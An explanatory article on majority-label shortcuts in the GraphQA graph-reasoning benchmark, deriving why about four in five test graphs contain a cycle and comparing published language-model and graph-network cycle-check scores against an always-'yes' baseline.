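# Majority-Label Shortcuts in Graph-Reasoning Benchmarks for Language Models

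## What is a majority-label shortcut in a graph-reasoning test?

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points and the links between pairs of them, such as airports and the flights between them. Researchers test how well large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can reason by describing small graphs in text and asking questions about them. A model takes a majority-label shortcut when it gives the most common answer every time without using the graph. This can earn a high score on yes-or-no questions if most of them have the same answer. In GraphQA, a widely used benchmark from Google Research, about 82% of the questions about closed loops have the answer "yes", so a model can score well on them by always answering "yes".

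### A graph with five nodes

The points are called nodes and the links are called edges. A cycle is a route that returns to its starting node without using any edge twice or passing through any other node twice. For example, a graph with nodes 0 to 4 and the edges 0–1, 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 has a cycle that goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Going from 0 to 1 and straight back is not a cycle, because it uses the same edge twice. If the edge 1–3 is removed, the remaining edges form a line from 0 to 4. The graph then has no cycles and is called acyclic.

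A graph like this is easy to check for cycles by hand, by repeatedly removing any node with fewer than two edges, together with its edge if it has one. The graph is acyclic if this removes every node, and contains a cycle otherwise. In the example, nodes 0 and 4 go first, and then the process stops because nodes 1, 2 and 3 still have two edges each. Without the edge 1–3, the graph would be a line, and the process would remove every node, starting from the ends. The check depends on the edges, and here a single edge out of five decides the answer.

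A language model takes in text, so somebody has to choose a way of writing the graph down, a text encoding. Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk Like a Graph*, the paper that introduced GraphQA, compared nine of them. In their adjacency encoding the nodes are numbers and each edge is a pair in brackets. After a sentence that explains the notation, the five-node example would read:

> G describes a graph among nodes 0, 1, 2, 3, and 4. The edges in G are: (0, 1) (1, 2) (1, 3) (2, 3) (3, 4).

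Their friendship encoding has common English first names in place of the numbers:

> G describes a friendship graph among James, Robert, John, Michael, and David. We have the following edges in G: James and Robert are friends. Robert and John are friends. Robert and Michael are friends. John and Michael are friends. Michael and David are friends.

James is node 0, Robert is node 1, and so on, so the cycle now runs through Robert, John and Michael. The correct answer to "Is there a cycle in this graph?" is "yes" in both versions.

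### GraphQA

Whether the choice of wording matters to a language model was the thing that Fatemi and colleagues set out to measure. Their interest was practical. Language models learn mostly from running text, sometimes miss obvious logical consequences or make things up, and have no knowledge of what happened after their training. Information in the form of a graph might help with all of this, provided that the models can read it. The researchers treated the model as a sealed box, with text going in and text coming out, and wrote the set-up as

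A = f(g(G), q(Q)),

where G is the graph, g the encoding that turns it into text, Q the question, q a way of rephrasing it, f the model and A the answer. They then varied the encoding, the phrasing and the type of graph, and watched what happened to the score.

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced a benchmark of this sort, NLGraph, with 5,902 problems in its standard version. Fatemi and colleagues thought that it left out several natural tasks and had too little variety in its graphs. GraphQA has seven basic tasks. In one the model must say whether a particular edge exists, and in another whether the graph contains a cycle (the cycle check). Three require a count of the nodes, the edges, or the edges at a given node (its degree). The last two require a list, either of the nodes that share an edge with a given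 node or of those that do not. The blog post *Talk like a graph* (Fatemi and Perozzi, 2024) compares GraphQA to an exam for language models.

Other researchers have since reused the test and added to it. *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2024) also tests models on counting triangles, on whether a path leads from one node to another, and on the length of the shortest path. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford and colleagues, 2024) takes its graphs and tasks from GraphQA. A quirk in the original graphs can therefore carry over into many later results.

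Some tasks are easier to guess than others. GraphQA's graphs have between 5 and 20 nodes, so the node-count question has sixteen possible answers, and a fixed answer would be right about 6% of the time if the sizes were evenly spread. A list of neighbours is much harder to guess, because in a ten-node graph any of the 512 combinations of the other nine nodes could be correct. A guesser can do well on the cycle check and the edge question, which have only two possible answers each.

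### Why researchers use graph puzzles

Graph puzzles are practical for testing reasoning because a computer can generate an unlimited number of them and work out the correct answers exactly. Fatemi and colleagues used the NetworkX software library both to generate their random graphs and to find the answers.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) make the case at more length in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*. They point out that graph problems are easier to mark automatically than mathematics problems, because the answer is typically a whole number or a named node. A program that marks mathematics has to recognise that 10% and 0.1 are the same. Testers can also make graph problems harder by using bigger graphs, and most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested got fewer than half of the problems right once the graphs had more than 120 nodes.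 Small changes to a graph produce a new problem, so the exact question and its answer are unlikely to have been in a model's training data. The paper also notes that OpenAI used a graph dataset, GraphWalks, to test how well GPT-5 handled long inputs.

The approach is still in use. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 100,000 examples covering 24 classical graph problems. A program generates the examples and computes the reference answers.

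Automatic generation, however, can produce a lopsided mix of answers without the researcher noticing. A person writing a yes-or-no quiz will probably notice if four answers in five are "yes". When a program draws graphs at random, the method for drawing them determines the mix of answers, and the researcher may only discover it by counting. Random graphs very often contain cycles, which explains GraphQA's 82%. *Less is More*, a 2025 study in which researchers trained a small language model on graph tasks, calls such a mix by its standard name, class imbalance, and limits how often any one answer may occur.

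### Two baselines

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Judging whether an accuracy is good requires a baseline, which is the score a very simple method would get on the same questions. A yes-or-no task has two obvious baselines that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about cycles, and the correct answer to 82 of them is "yes". Without looking at a single graph, someone could get about 50 right, give or take ten or so, by tossing a coin for each question, or exactly 82 right by answering "yes" every time. The coin-flip baseline is therefore 50%, and the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, is 82%.

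A little algebra shows that the second figure is the one to beat. Let p be the share of questions whose answer is "yes", and let a guesser who ignores the graphs say "yes" with probability q. The guesser is right when both are "yes" or both are "no", so the expected accuracy is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.82, this equals 0.18 + 0.64q. A guesser who knows the mix and says "yes" 82% of the time to match it gets only about 0.70. The expression rises to its maximum of 0.82 at q = 1, so on average no method of guessing does better than "yes" every time. A coin flip (q = 0.5) scores 50% whatever the mix. Wang and colleagues, for instance, list 50% as the random score on the cycle task in NLGraph, and a reader could not tell from that number alone whether half of the NLGraph answers were "yes" or nearly all of them.

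How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the task. In GraphQA's edge question, the answer is "no" 53.96% of the time, so always giving the most common answer scores only four points higher than flipping a coin. In the cycle check, the difference is 32 points. Google's PaLM 62B averaged 76.0% on the cycle check across the nine encodings without worked examples. That looks like a fair amount of skill compared with a coin flip, but it is six points below what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

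This is an old problem in machine learning, and the remedy is easy. The Python library scikit-learn includes a "dummy" classifier that can predict the most common label in its data for every input. In the documentation's toy example, three of the four labels are the same, so the dummy scores 0.75. Google's online machine learning course gives an example with 100 tumours, nine of them malignant. A model classifies 91 correctly but catches only one of the malignant tumours. A rule that calls every tumour benign also gets 91 right, although it catches none of them.

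### Shortcuts

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that scores well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. The standard reference, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on the usual benchmarks but fail when conditions get harder. It contrasts them with the intended solution, which keeps working under those conditions.

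One of their examples closely resembles a majority-label shortcut. A program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the image. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, the program could guess reasonably well from each hospital's pneumonia rate.

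Always answering "yes" to the cycle check is cruder, because the rule ignores the input. In the notation of Fatemi and colleagues, A stays the same whatever G is. The rule's accuracy equals the share of graphs that contain a cycle, so it would score 50% on a test where half of the graphs are acyclic and zero on a test where all of them are. The strike-out check described earlier would get every question right on both tests.

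On the original test, however, the score may not show whether a model reasoned about the graph or used a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons, which a program can solve by the object's shape, size or position. As long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures, all three rules work, and nobody can tell from the results which one the program uses. Similarly, a model could score 82% on GraphQA's cycle check by answering "yes" every time, or by working through the edges and getting 18 graphs in 100 wrong.

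### Ways of putting the question

The answer depends partly on what the researchers gave the model besides the question and whether they trained it first. A few common terms describe these conditions.

- A zero-shot prompt contains the graph and the question, and no worked examples.
- A few-shot prompt also contains a handful of similar questions with their correct answers.
- A chain-of-thought prompt contains examples that someone has solved step by step, so that the model will write out steps of its own. (A zero-shot variant replaces the examples with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step".)
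- Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the task, which changes the model's internal numbers, its weights.
- A soft prompt is a string of numbers, found by training, that researchers put in front of the question while leaving the model's weights alone.
- A graph neural network is a separate kind of program that takes the nodes and edges directly, with no text, and builds up its description of each node from those of its neighbours.

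Training makes a shortcut easier to acquire, because a model that sees thousands of questions with their answers can learn how often each answer is correct. Perozzi and colleagues effectively demonstrated this with one of their comparison methods, an ordinary soft prompt that was the same for every question. The model had no access to the graph, so training could teach only which answer tends to be right. They therefore treat the result as equivalent to a majority classifier. The soft prompt scored 83.2% on the cycle check.

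## Why do about four in five GraphQA graphs contain a cycle?

Most GraphQA graphs contain a cycle because a graph without cycles can have only a few edges, and GraphQA's generator usually produces more. Fatemi and colleagues report the share as 81.96% without deriving it. The calculations below estimate it from the settings they list and are not results from the paper.

### How the program draws a graph

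GraphQA's main experiments use Erdős–Rényi graphs, named after the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, who wrote about random graphs in 1959. The method needs a number of nodes, n, and an edge probability, p. The program goes through every pair of nodes and, in effect, tosses a biased coin that comes up heads with probability p. Heads means that the pair gets an edge. Five nodes make 10 pairs, and in general n nodes make

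N = n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which is 45 for ten nodes and 190 for twenty.

Each GraphQA graph has between 5 and 20 nodes, and the program draws a fresh edge probability p between 0 and 1 for each graph. A ten-node graph gets four or five edges on average when p = 0.1 and about 40 when p = 0.9. The program presumably draws both the number of nodes and p uniformly, which would give averages of 12.5 nodes and 41.25 edges. The released data roughly match this. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* reports averages of 12.37 nodes and 39.79 edges for the 500 test graphs.

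Those averages explain much of the skew. An acyclic graph with 12 nodes can have at most 11 edges, and the typical test graph has more than three times as many. Erdős–Rényi graphs are sparse only when p is small, though Fatemi and colleagues describe them as tending to be sparse. When p is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average graph has half of all possible edges.

### Every number of edges is equally likely

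Drawing p at random has a neat consequence. Suppose that the program gives each of the N pairs its own random number between 0 and 1, and adds the edge if that number is below p. This is the same as tossing the biased coin. But p is itself a random number between 0 and 1, so there are now N + 1 numbers, all drawn in the same way, and the number of edges is just how many of the others fall below p. Since p is as likely to be the smallest of the N + 1 as the second smallest, or the largest, every edge count from 0 to N has the same probability. Calculus gives the same result:

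P(m edges) = ∫₀¹ C(N, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵐ dp = 1/(N + 1),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m pairs out of N.

Few of these edge counts allow a graph to have no cycle. Any graph with n nodes can be built by starting with the nodes alone and adding edges one at a time. An edge between two separate pieces joins them, which reduces the number of pieces by one. An edge within a piece closes a cycle, because its two ends were already connected. There can be at most n − 1 joins, so a graph with n or more edges must contain a cycle.

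An acyclic graph therefore has between 0 and n − 1 edges. That is n of the N + 1 equally likely counts, so the share of acyclic graphs is at most

n/(N + 1).

This limit is 5/11, or 45%, for five nodes and 20/191, or 10.5%, for twenty. Its average over all sizes from 5 to 20 nodes is 20.7%, so at least 79.3% of the graphs must contain a cycle. This bound from counting edges is within three points of the published 81.96%.

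### Five nodes, worked exactly

The true share of acyclic graphs is a little below the limit, because a graph with as few as three edges can contain a cycle (a triangle). The correction depends on how often a graph with a given number of edges is acyclic.

Under the coin-tossing method, all graphs with the same nodes and the same number of edges are equally likely, since each has probability pᵐ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵐ. For a given edge count, the method is therefore equivalent to the G(n, m) model in NetworkX's *random graphs*, which picks uniformly from all graphs with n nodes and m edges. The chance that such a graph is acyclic is the number of acyclic graphs with n nodes and m edges divided by the number of all graphs of that size. Mathematicians call acyclic graphs forests, and OEIS's *A138464*, a table in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists how many there are for each number of nodes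 and edges. The figures for five nodes are as follows.

| Edges | All graphs | Acyclic graphs | Acyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| 3 | 120 | 110 | 91.7% |
| 4 | 210 | 125 | 59.5% |
| 5 to 10 | 638 | 0 | 0% |

The ten graphs with three edges that are not acyclic are the ten possible triangles. Each of the eleven edge counts has probability 1/11, so the overall share is the sum of the shares divided by eleven:

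(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.917 + 0.595)/11 ≈ 0.41.

About 41% of five-node graphs are acyclic, and 59% contain a cycle.

### Larger graphs nearly always have cycles

The same sum for other sizes shows how quickly acyclic graphs become rare.

| Nodes | Possible edges | Upper limit on acyclic share | Acyclic share | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 45.5% | 41.0% | 59.0% |
| 6 | 15 | 37.5% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
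| 7 | 21 | 31.8% | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| 8 | 28 | 27.6% | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| 9 | 36 | 24.3% | 19.0% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 45 | 21.7% | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| 20 | 190 | 10.5% | about 7% | about 93% |

The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, while the maximum number of edges in an acyclic graph grows only linearly. The last row is an estimate extrapolated from the exact figures for five to ten nodes. With the sizes in between estimated the same way, an average of about 84% of graphs across all sixteen sizes contain a cycle.

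That is two points above the 81.96% in the paper. Graph sizes may explain part of the difference. The 1,000 training graphs in the released data average 11.90 nodes and 37.01 edges, which is closer to the averages expected for sizes from 5 to 19 (12 nodes and 37.7 edges) than for sizes from 5 to 20. If the program stopped at 19, the predicted share would be about 83%. The soft prompt of Perozzi and colleagues, which could learn only the most common answer, scored 83.2%. If it always answered "yes", then 83.2% of the graphs in their test set had a cycle. Chance also typically moves the share by one to two points in a set of 500 graphs.

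The chance of a cycle therefore depends heavily on graph size. About six in ten five-node graphs have a cycle, compared with more than nine in ten twenty-node graphs. On the original test, however, a guesser who knows each graph's size can do no better than one who always says "yes", because "yes" is the more likely answer at every size.

Graph size is still linked to the answer, which matters if someone later selects equal numbers of graphs with and without cycles. By the same estimates, about six in ten acyclic graphs have ten nodes or fewer, compared with a third of graphs with cycles. In a balanced sample, small size would therefore be a useful hint that the answer is "no".

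### The other generators

Erdős–Rényi graphs are one of seven kinds of graph in GraphQA. Fatemi and colleagues used the others in a separate experiment on whether graph structure affects a model's performance. For several of these other kinds, one can answer the cycle question from the generator's name alone.

| Generator | Graphs | How it builds a graph | Does the graph have a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
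| Erdős–Rényi | 500 | Tosses a coin for each pair | Usually, with p drawn from 0 to 1 |
| Barabási–Albert | 500 | Adds nodes one by one and links each to m earlier ones | Depends on m |
| Scale-free network | 500 | Grows a graph in which a few nodes collect many edges | Depends on the starting graph and settings |
| Stochastic block model | 500 | Splits the nodes into communities, with separate edge probabilities within and between them | Depends on the probabilities |
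| Complete | 100 | Links every pair | Always |
| Star | 100 | Links one central node to all the others | Never |
| Path | 100 | Links the nodes in a line | Never |

In the Barabási–Albert method, a single setting can determine whether a whole family of graphs contains cycles. Each new node links to m existing nodes, with a preference for those that already have many edges. If m is 1, a new node can't close a loop, so the graph is a tree (a connected graph without cycles) and the answer is "no". SageMath's *Random graphs* confirms this with a six-node example. If m is 2 or more, a new node links to at least two nodes that already have a route between them, which closes a cycle and makes the answer "yes". Fatemi and colleagues list settings such as the edge probability for Erdős–Rényi graphs and the number of communities in the block model (2 to 10), but they don't list a value for m.

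NetworkX, the library that Fatemi and colleagues used, has a function for generating scale-free networks, *scale_free_graph*, that by default starts from a ring of three nodes and grows the rest around it. They do not name the function they called, but if it was this one with its default start, all 500 of their scale-free graphs contain a cycle. In the block model, whether a graph contains a cycle depends on its density, much as it does for Erdős–Rényi graphs.

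### Why variety does not balance the answers

Fatemi and colleagues give several reasons for mixing seven graph generators, none of which requires "yes" and "no" answers to be equally common. They wanted the mixture to cover a wide range of graph properties, avoid bias, and resemble real-world graphs more closely. By bias they mean that some graphs make a problem easier or harder than others do. In their blog post, they also say that the mix ensures breadth in the number of connections.

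The mixture of cyclic and acyclic graphs is likely to be far from even. There are 2,300 graphs, so an even split would need 1,150 acyclic ones. The paths and stars supply 200, and the Erdős–Rényi graphs about 80 more. The remaining 870 would have to come from the 1,500 Barabási–Albert, scale-free and block-model graphs. If the scale-free graphs all grew from a ring, they all contain a cycle, and 870 of the other 1,000 graphs would have to be acyclic. Setting m to 1 would make all 500 Barabási–Albert graphs acyclic, but nearly three quarters of the block-model graphs would still have to be acyclic.

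If instead none of those 1,500 graphs is acyclic, the mixture has 280 acyclic graphs out of 2,300, and "yes" is correct 88% of the time. Adding generators would then have made the skew worse. We can't tell from the published 81.96% which case holds, because that figure covers only the experiment with Erdős–Rényi graphs.

In the sets of 100, a model can also answer correctly by recognising a star or a complete graph, without looking for a cycle. Models' accuracy on each kind of graph depends heavily on which answer is correct for that kind.

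### What other settings would do

CLRS, a benchmark that tests neural networks on classical algorithms, has more lopsided settings than GraphQA. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) criticises it for using a fixed edge probability, in most cases 0.5. With a probability of 0.5, the number of edges stays close to half the maximum, and it takes many samples to get a varied set of graphs.

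If GraphQA fixed the edge probability p at 0.5, almost all of its larger graphs would contain a cycle. Every graph of a given size would be equally likely, so the acyclic share would be the number of acyclic graphs divided by the number of all graphs. For five nodes that is 291 out of 1,024, or 28%. For ten nodes it is about 206 million out of 35 trillion, or six in a million. GraphQA instead draws p afresh for each graph, which produces more acyclic graphs because some graphs of every size are very sparse.

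Density can also reveal the answer in tasks other than cycle detection. The same paper discusses the task of finding bridges, which are edges whose removal splits a connected part of the graph in two. A very sparse graph has obvious bridges and a dense one has none. The paper reports 98.69% accuracy on this task for one of its models and remarks that the task seems solved "at first sight".

Fixing the edge probability at a low value makes most graphs acyclic instead. With ten nodes and p = 0.1, about 85% of graphs are acyclic, so a model that always answered "no" would do well. With p = 0.2, only 28% are acyclic. *GraphWiz* (2024), which describes a language model trained on graph problems, also notes that higher density in its Erdős–Rényi graphs may make cycles more common and therefore easier to detect.

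The answers balance at some p between those two values, near 0.16 for ten-node graphs. But at that p, about 96% of five-node graphs are acyclic and nearly every twenty-node graph has a cycle. Five-node graphs would need a p of about 0.4 to balance. A benchmark with mixed sizes and one well-chosen p could therefore have as many "yes" answers as "no" answers overall, but a model could still score highly by counting the nodes. In that respect it would be worse than GraphQA, where knowing the size does not help.

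Generating larger graphs with the same method would also increase the skew. The limit on the acyclic share, n/(N + 1), is slightly less than 2/(n − 1), so it falls to about 2% at 100 nodes. *Less is More* trains its models on graphs with 20 to 100 nodes. If those graphs came from GraphQA's Erdős–Rényi method, at most about 4% of them would be acyclic. Without the study's cap on repeated answers, a model that always answered "yes" would then score at least about 96%.

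## How do published scores compare with always answering "yes"?

Most of the first published cycle-check scores are lower than the score for always answering "yes". Fatemi and colleagues tested seven language models with five kinds of prompt and averaged each combination over the nine encodings. Of the 35 averages, 27 are below 81.96%, the reported share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". The models date from 2022 and 2023, so these scores are outdated, but later papers still copy some of them into their tables.

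| Model | Zero-shot | "Step by step" | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Chain of thought, graph first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 76.0 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 58.0 | 52.1 |
| PaLM 2 XXS | 61.5 | 13.7 | 26.0 | 77.0 | 68.4 |
| PaLM 2 XS | 15.6 | 14.2 | 27.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| PaLM 2 S | 74.7 | 16.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| PaLM 2 L | 83.3 | 22.4 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 XXS | 20.8 | 33.9 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
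| Flan-PaLM 2 XS | 84.4 | 59.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 88.8 |

PaLM 2 comes in sizes from XXS, the smallest, to L, and the Flan versions were further trained to follow instructions. The last column gives results for a chain-of-thought prompt with an added instruction to construct the graph's nodes and edges first.

Fatemi and colleagues note that PaLM 62B, the model in their main table, does worse than the majority baseline on the cycle check. It also does worse on the edge question, where it averages 44.5% zero-shot and always answering "no" would score 53.96%. The exception, reported in their appendix, is Flan-PaLM 2 XS, which beats the baseline on the cycle check with four of the five prompts and reaches 91.8% with its best encodings. Size can't be the reason, because the much larger PaLM 2 L reaches at most 83.8% with any encoding.

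Telling a model to think step by step lowered the average for six of the seven models. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the extra prompt is unnecessary because basic graph tasks don't need several steps of reasoning. That explanation fits the cycle check poorly, since the task involves following a route around the graph. It also doesn't explain why PaLM 62B fell to 32.3%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Perhaps the model answered "no" more often, which would lower its score because "no" is rarely the right answer on this test.

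Some of the low scores may also reflect the form of the replies. PaLM 2 XS scored exactly 0% with three encodings in the zero-shot test. Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would score above 0%, because each answer is correct for some graphs. Getting every question wrong would take as much information about the graphs as getting every question right. More likely, the replies contained nothing that the marking recognised as a correct answer.

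### Two figures for one baseline

The published share of 81.96% must come from a different, probably larger, set of graphs than these scores do, so it is not quite the right baseline for them. Each score for a single encoding is a multiple of 0.2%, as it must be on a test of 500 questions, but 81.96% of 500 is 409.8, which is not a whole number.

Several results suggest that the correct answer is "yes" for 83.2% of the 500 test graphs, or 416 graphs. PaLM 2 L scored exactly 83.2% zero-shot with eight of the nine encodings, and 83.8% with the ninth. The soft prompt that Perozzi and colleagues trained without access to the graphs also scored 83.2%. A model that worked through the edges would probably make slightly different mistakes with each encoding, so its score would vary by a question or two. The simplest explanation is that PaLM 2 L answered "yes" to every question in those eight tests.

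If so, it wasn't because the model couldn't read the graphs. In the same zero-shot tests, it counted the nodes correctly every time with the adjacency encoding. With the incident encoding, which lists each node's neighbours together, it gave the correct node degree 85.0% of the time.

Only five of the 35 averages are above a baseline of 83.2%. Four belong to Flan-PaLM 2 XS, and the fifth, PaLM 2 L's, is above it by a tenth of a point. The gap between 81.96% and 83.2% matters here because many of the scores in these tables are within two points of the baseline, though it would hardly matter for a model that scores 95%.

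### Do some encodings help more than others?

PaLM 62B's zero-shot scores range from 68.8% with the incident encoding to 82.0% with the friendship encoding. Fatemi and colleagues take this as evidence that familiar names help on tasks whose answer is not a number. That conclusion is doubtful because always answering "yes" would score 83.2%, slightly more than the best of the nine scores.

A model could score anywhere in this range without using the graphs. By the earlier formula for guessers, a model that answers "yes" 78% of the time on a test with 83.2% "yes" answers scores about 69%, and one that answers "yes" 98% of the time scores about 82%. The accuracies are therefore consistent with the friendship encoding either helping PaLM 62B find cycles or just making it answer "yes" more often.

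Other figures from the same tables are evidence against the idea that names help. The co-authorship encoding uses the same English first names as the friendship encoding and differs mainly in saying that two people "wrote a paper together", but it scores 70.8%, eleven points lower. The ranking of encodings also changes with the prompt. The incident encoding is PaLM 62B's worst in the zero-shot test but its best with chain-of-thought prompts, at 62.6%. PaLM 2 XXS scores 82.6% zero-shot with the adjacency encoding, which uses numbered nodes, and only 65.2% with the friendship encoding.

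A second experiment has the same weakness. Fatemi and colleagues rewrote the friendship encoding so that the links varied at random among relationships such as friends, colleagues, spouses and neighbours. PaLM 2 XXS improved from 65.2% to 84.4% on the cycle check, but a stronger leaning towards "yes" would account for nearly all of the gain, because 84.4% is only six more correct answers than always answering "yes" would give. Fatemi and colleagues suggest instead that the varied wording gave the model more information and was closer to the text it had learned from. With chain-of-thought prompts, the varied wording lowered the score from 77.4% to 74.4%.

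The broader claim that encodings matter is better supported, because it also rests on tasks that are hard to guess. When PaLM 62B had to list a node's neighbours, it was right 53.8% of the time with the incident encoding, 19.8% with adjacency and 4.0% with friendship. A habit of answering "yes" could not produce these differences. The incident encoding may do best because it puts each node's neighbours in one sentence.

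### From 21% to 83% with a few examples

Flan-PaLM 2 XXS has the largest jump in the tables. Its average score on the cycle check rises from 20.8% zero-shot to 82.6% with a few worked examples. This increase does not by itself show that the examples taught the model to find cycles, because the score also depends on the mix of answers.

The two scores are close to those from always answering "no" and always answering "yes", which would be about 16.8% and 83.2% on the 500 test graphs (18.0% and 82.0% using the published share). The examples may simply have switched the model from one habitual answer to the other. This is an inference, because the tables give only overall accuracy, not separate accuracy for graphs with and without cycles.

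The model can't have given the same answer every time in either setting, though, because a fixed answer would score the same in every encoding. Its scores range from 15.2% to 32.4% zero-shot and from 80.2% to 85.4% with examples. Unrecognised replies may also have lowered the zero-shot scores, as they seem to have done for PaLM 2 XS.

The model is unlikely to have learned to read graphs from the examples, because its average score for listing a node's neighbours barely changed, going from 8.2% to 8.6%. If the examples had taught it to follow edges, that score should have risen more.

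### A prompt that never sees the graph

Perozzi and colleagues included a control that measures the baseline directly. Their method, GraphToken, uses a graph neural network to turn each graph into a short series of numbers, which go into the language model before the question. Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and changes only the graph network, to make the correct reply (for example, "Yes, there exists a cycle in this graph") more probable. The control is the soft prompt described earlier, which is the same for every question and so can learn only which answer is most often right.

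The following table compares the control with GraphToken on the four tasks where the control does best.

| Task | Zero-shot | Soft prompt | GraphToken | Gain over zero-shot | Gain over soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle check | 76.0 | 83.2 | 95.6 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| Reachability | 84.9 | 83.8 | 93.2 | 8.3 | 9.4 |
| Edge existence | 44.5 | 54.4 | 73.8 | 29.3 | 19.4 |
| Shortest path | 11.5 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 52.3 | 17.6 |

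The reachability task is to decide whether a path leads from one node to another. The typical test graph has so many edges that the answer is usually "yes". The answer to the shortest-path task is a number, yet a constant answer scores 46.2%. That constant is probably 1, because two nodes that share an edge are one step apart and, judging by the edge question, about 46% of pairs share an edge.

GraphToken clearly beats the baseline on all four tasks. On the cycle check, the soft prompt gets 84 of the 500 questions wrong and GraphToken gets 22 wrong, so reading the graph removes about three quarters of the errors. The ranking of the four results depends on the comparison. Shortest path has by far the largest gain over zero-shot prompting, at 52.3 points, but the soft prompt gains 34.7 of those points without a graph, and GraphToken removes only a third of the remaining errors. Measured by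 the share of the soft prompt's errors that GraphToken removes, shortest path is the weakest result and the cycle check is the strongest.

Another reason to prefer the soft prompt as a baseline is that GraphToken's gain over zero-shot prompting partly reflects a change of language model. The prompting scores in the GraphToken paper are identical to the PaLM 62B averages of Fatemi and colleagues, while GraphToken itself runs on Flan-PaLM 2 S.

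Perozzi and colleagues report the soft prompt's scores next to their own and explain that it does well mainly by predicting the majority label. They give the label shares for two tasks. In the cycle task, 82% of the questions are about graphs with a cycle, and in the edge task, 54% are about edges that don't exist. They don't give the shares for reachability or shortest path, so the soft prompt's scores have to serve as the baseline there. The table also doesn't mark the prompting rows as results from a different model. Still, readers can work out the baseline for every task, which most later papers don't allow.

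### Graph neural networks that stop at the baseline

The figures 83.2% and 83.8% appear again in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, for which researchers trained several types of model on GraphQA tasks, first with 1,000 examples and then with 100,000.

| Model | Cycle check, 1,000 examples | Cycle check, 100,000 | Reachability, 1,000 | Reachability, 100,000 |
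|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| GIN | 98.8 | 83.2 | 93.8 | 94.0 |
| MPNN | 99.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Small transformer | 97.1 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 98.0 |

The first three are graph neural networks, which differ in how they combine information from neighbouring nodes. The transformer, the kind of network that language models use, has about 60 million parameters, very few by current standards.

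The GCN (graph convolutional network) gets the same score as the soft prompt on both tasks, to the tenth of a point, and training it on a hundred times as much data changes neither score. It almost certainly gives the same answer to every question. Its 83.2% is therefore no evidence that it has learned anything about cycles, though in a table without a baseline that score looks like a respectable fourth place.

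The GCN's design may explain its poor result. A GCN describes each node by averaging the descriptions of its neighbours. If all the nodes start with the same description, every average is the same, and the network can't tell a dense graph from a sparse one. Perozzi and colleagues also used a GCN to read graphs in one version of GraphToken, but each node started with numbers that reflect its position in the graph or its identity. That version scored 96.4% on the cycle check.

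The GIN (graph isomorphism network) scored 98.8% after training on 1,000 examples but only 83.2% after 100,000. Since it had already learned the task from the smaller sample, the longer training run presumably went wrong and ended in a constant answer. Without the always-"yes" baseline, a reader might mistake this for a moderate loss of accuracy.

The other results are far enough above the baseline to be informative. An MPNN (message-passing neural network) got every test question right after the larger training run. The study also takes PaLM 62B prompting scores from Fatemi and colleagues and concludes that transformers trained for these tasks outperform much larger language models that are only prompted. That conclusion holds, but the comparison overstates the trained models' advantage. On the cycle check, the small transformer is 21 points ahead of zero-shot prompting but only 14 points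 ahead of always answering "yes". The study's tables compare the trained models with GraphToken but omit the soft prompt.

### Scores from 2025

By 2025, scores on the cycle check were well above the baseline. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 95.4% for GraphWiz, a language model other researchers trained on graph problems. Its tables give no majority baseline. In the following selection from its GraphQA results, the first row is the soft prompt of Perozzi and colleagues, added for comparison.

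| Model | Cycle check | Edge existence | Shortest path | Node count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt, no graph | 83.2 | 54.4 | 46.2 | 5.6 |
| GCoder | 66.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| GraphWiz | 95.4 | 61.4 | 2.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.6 | 87.0 | 45.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing a program | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

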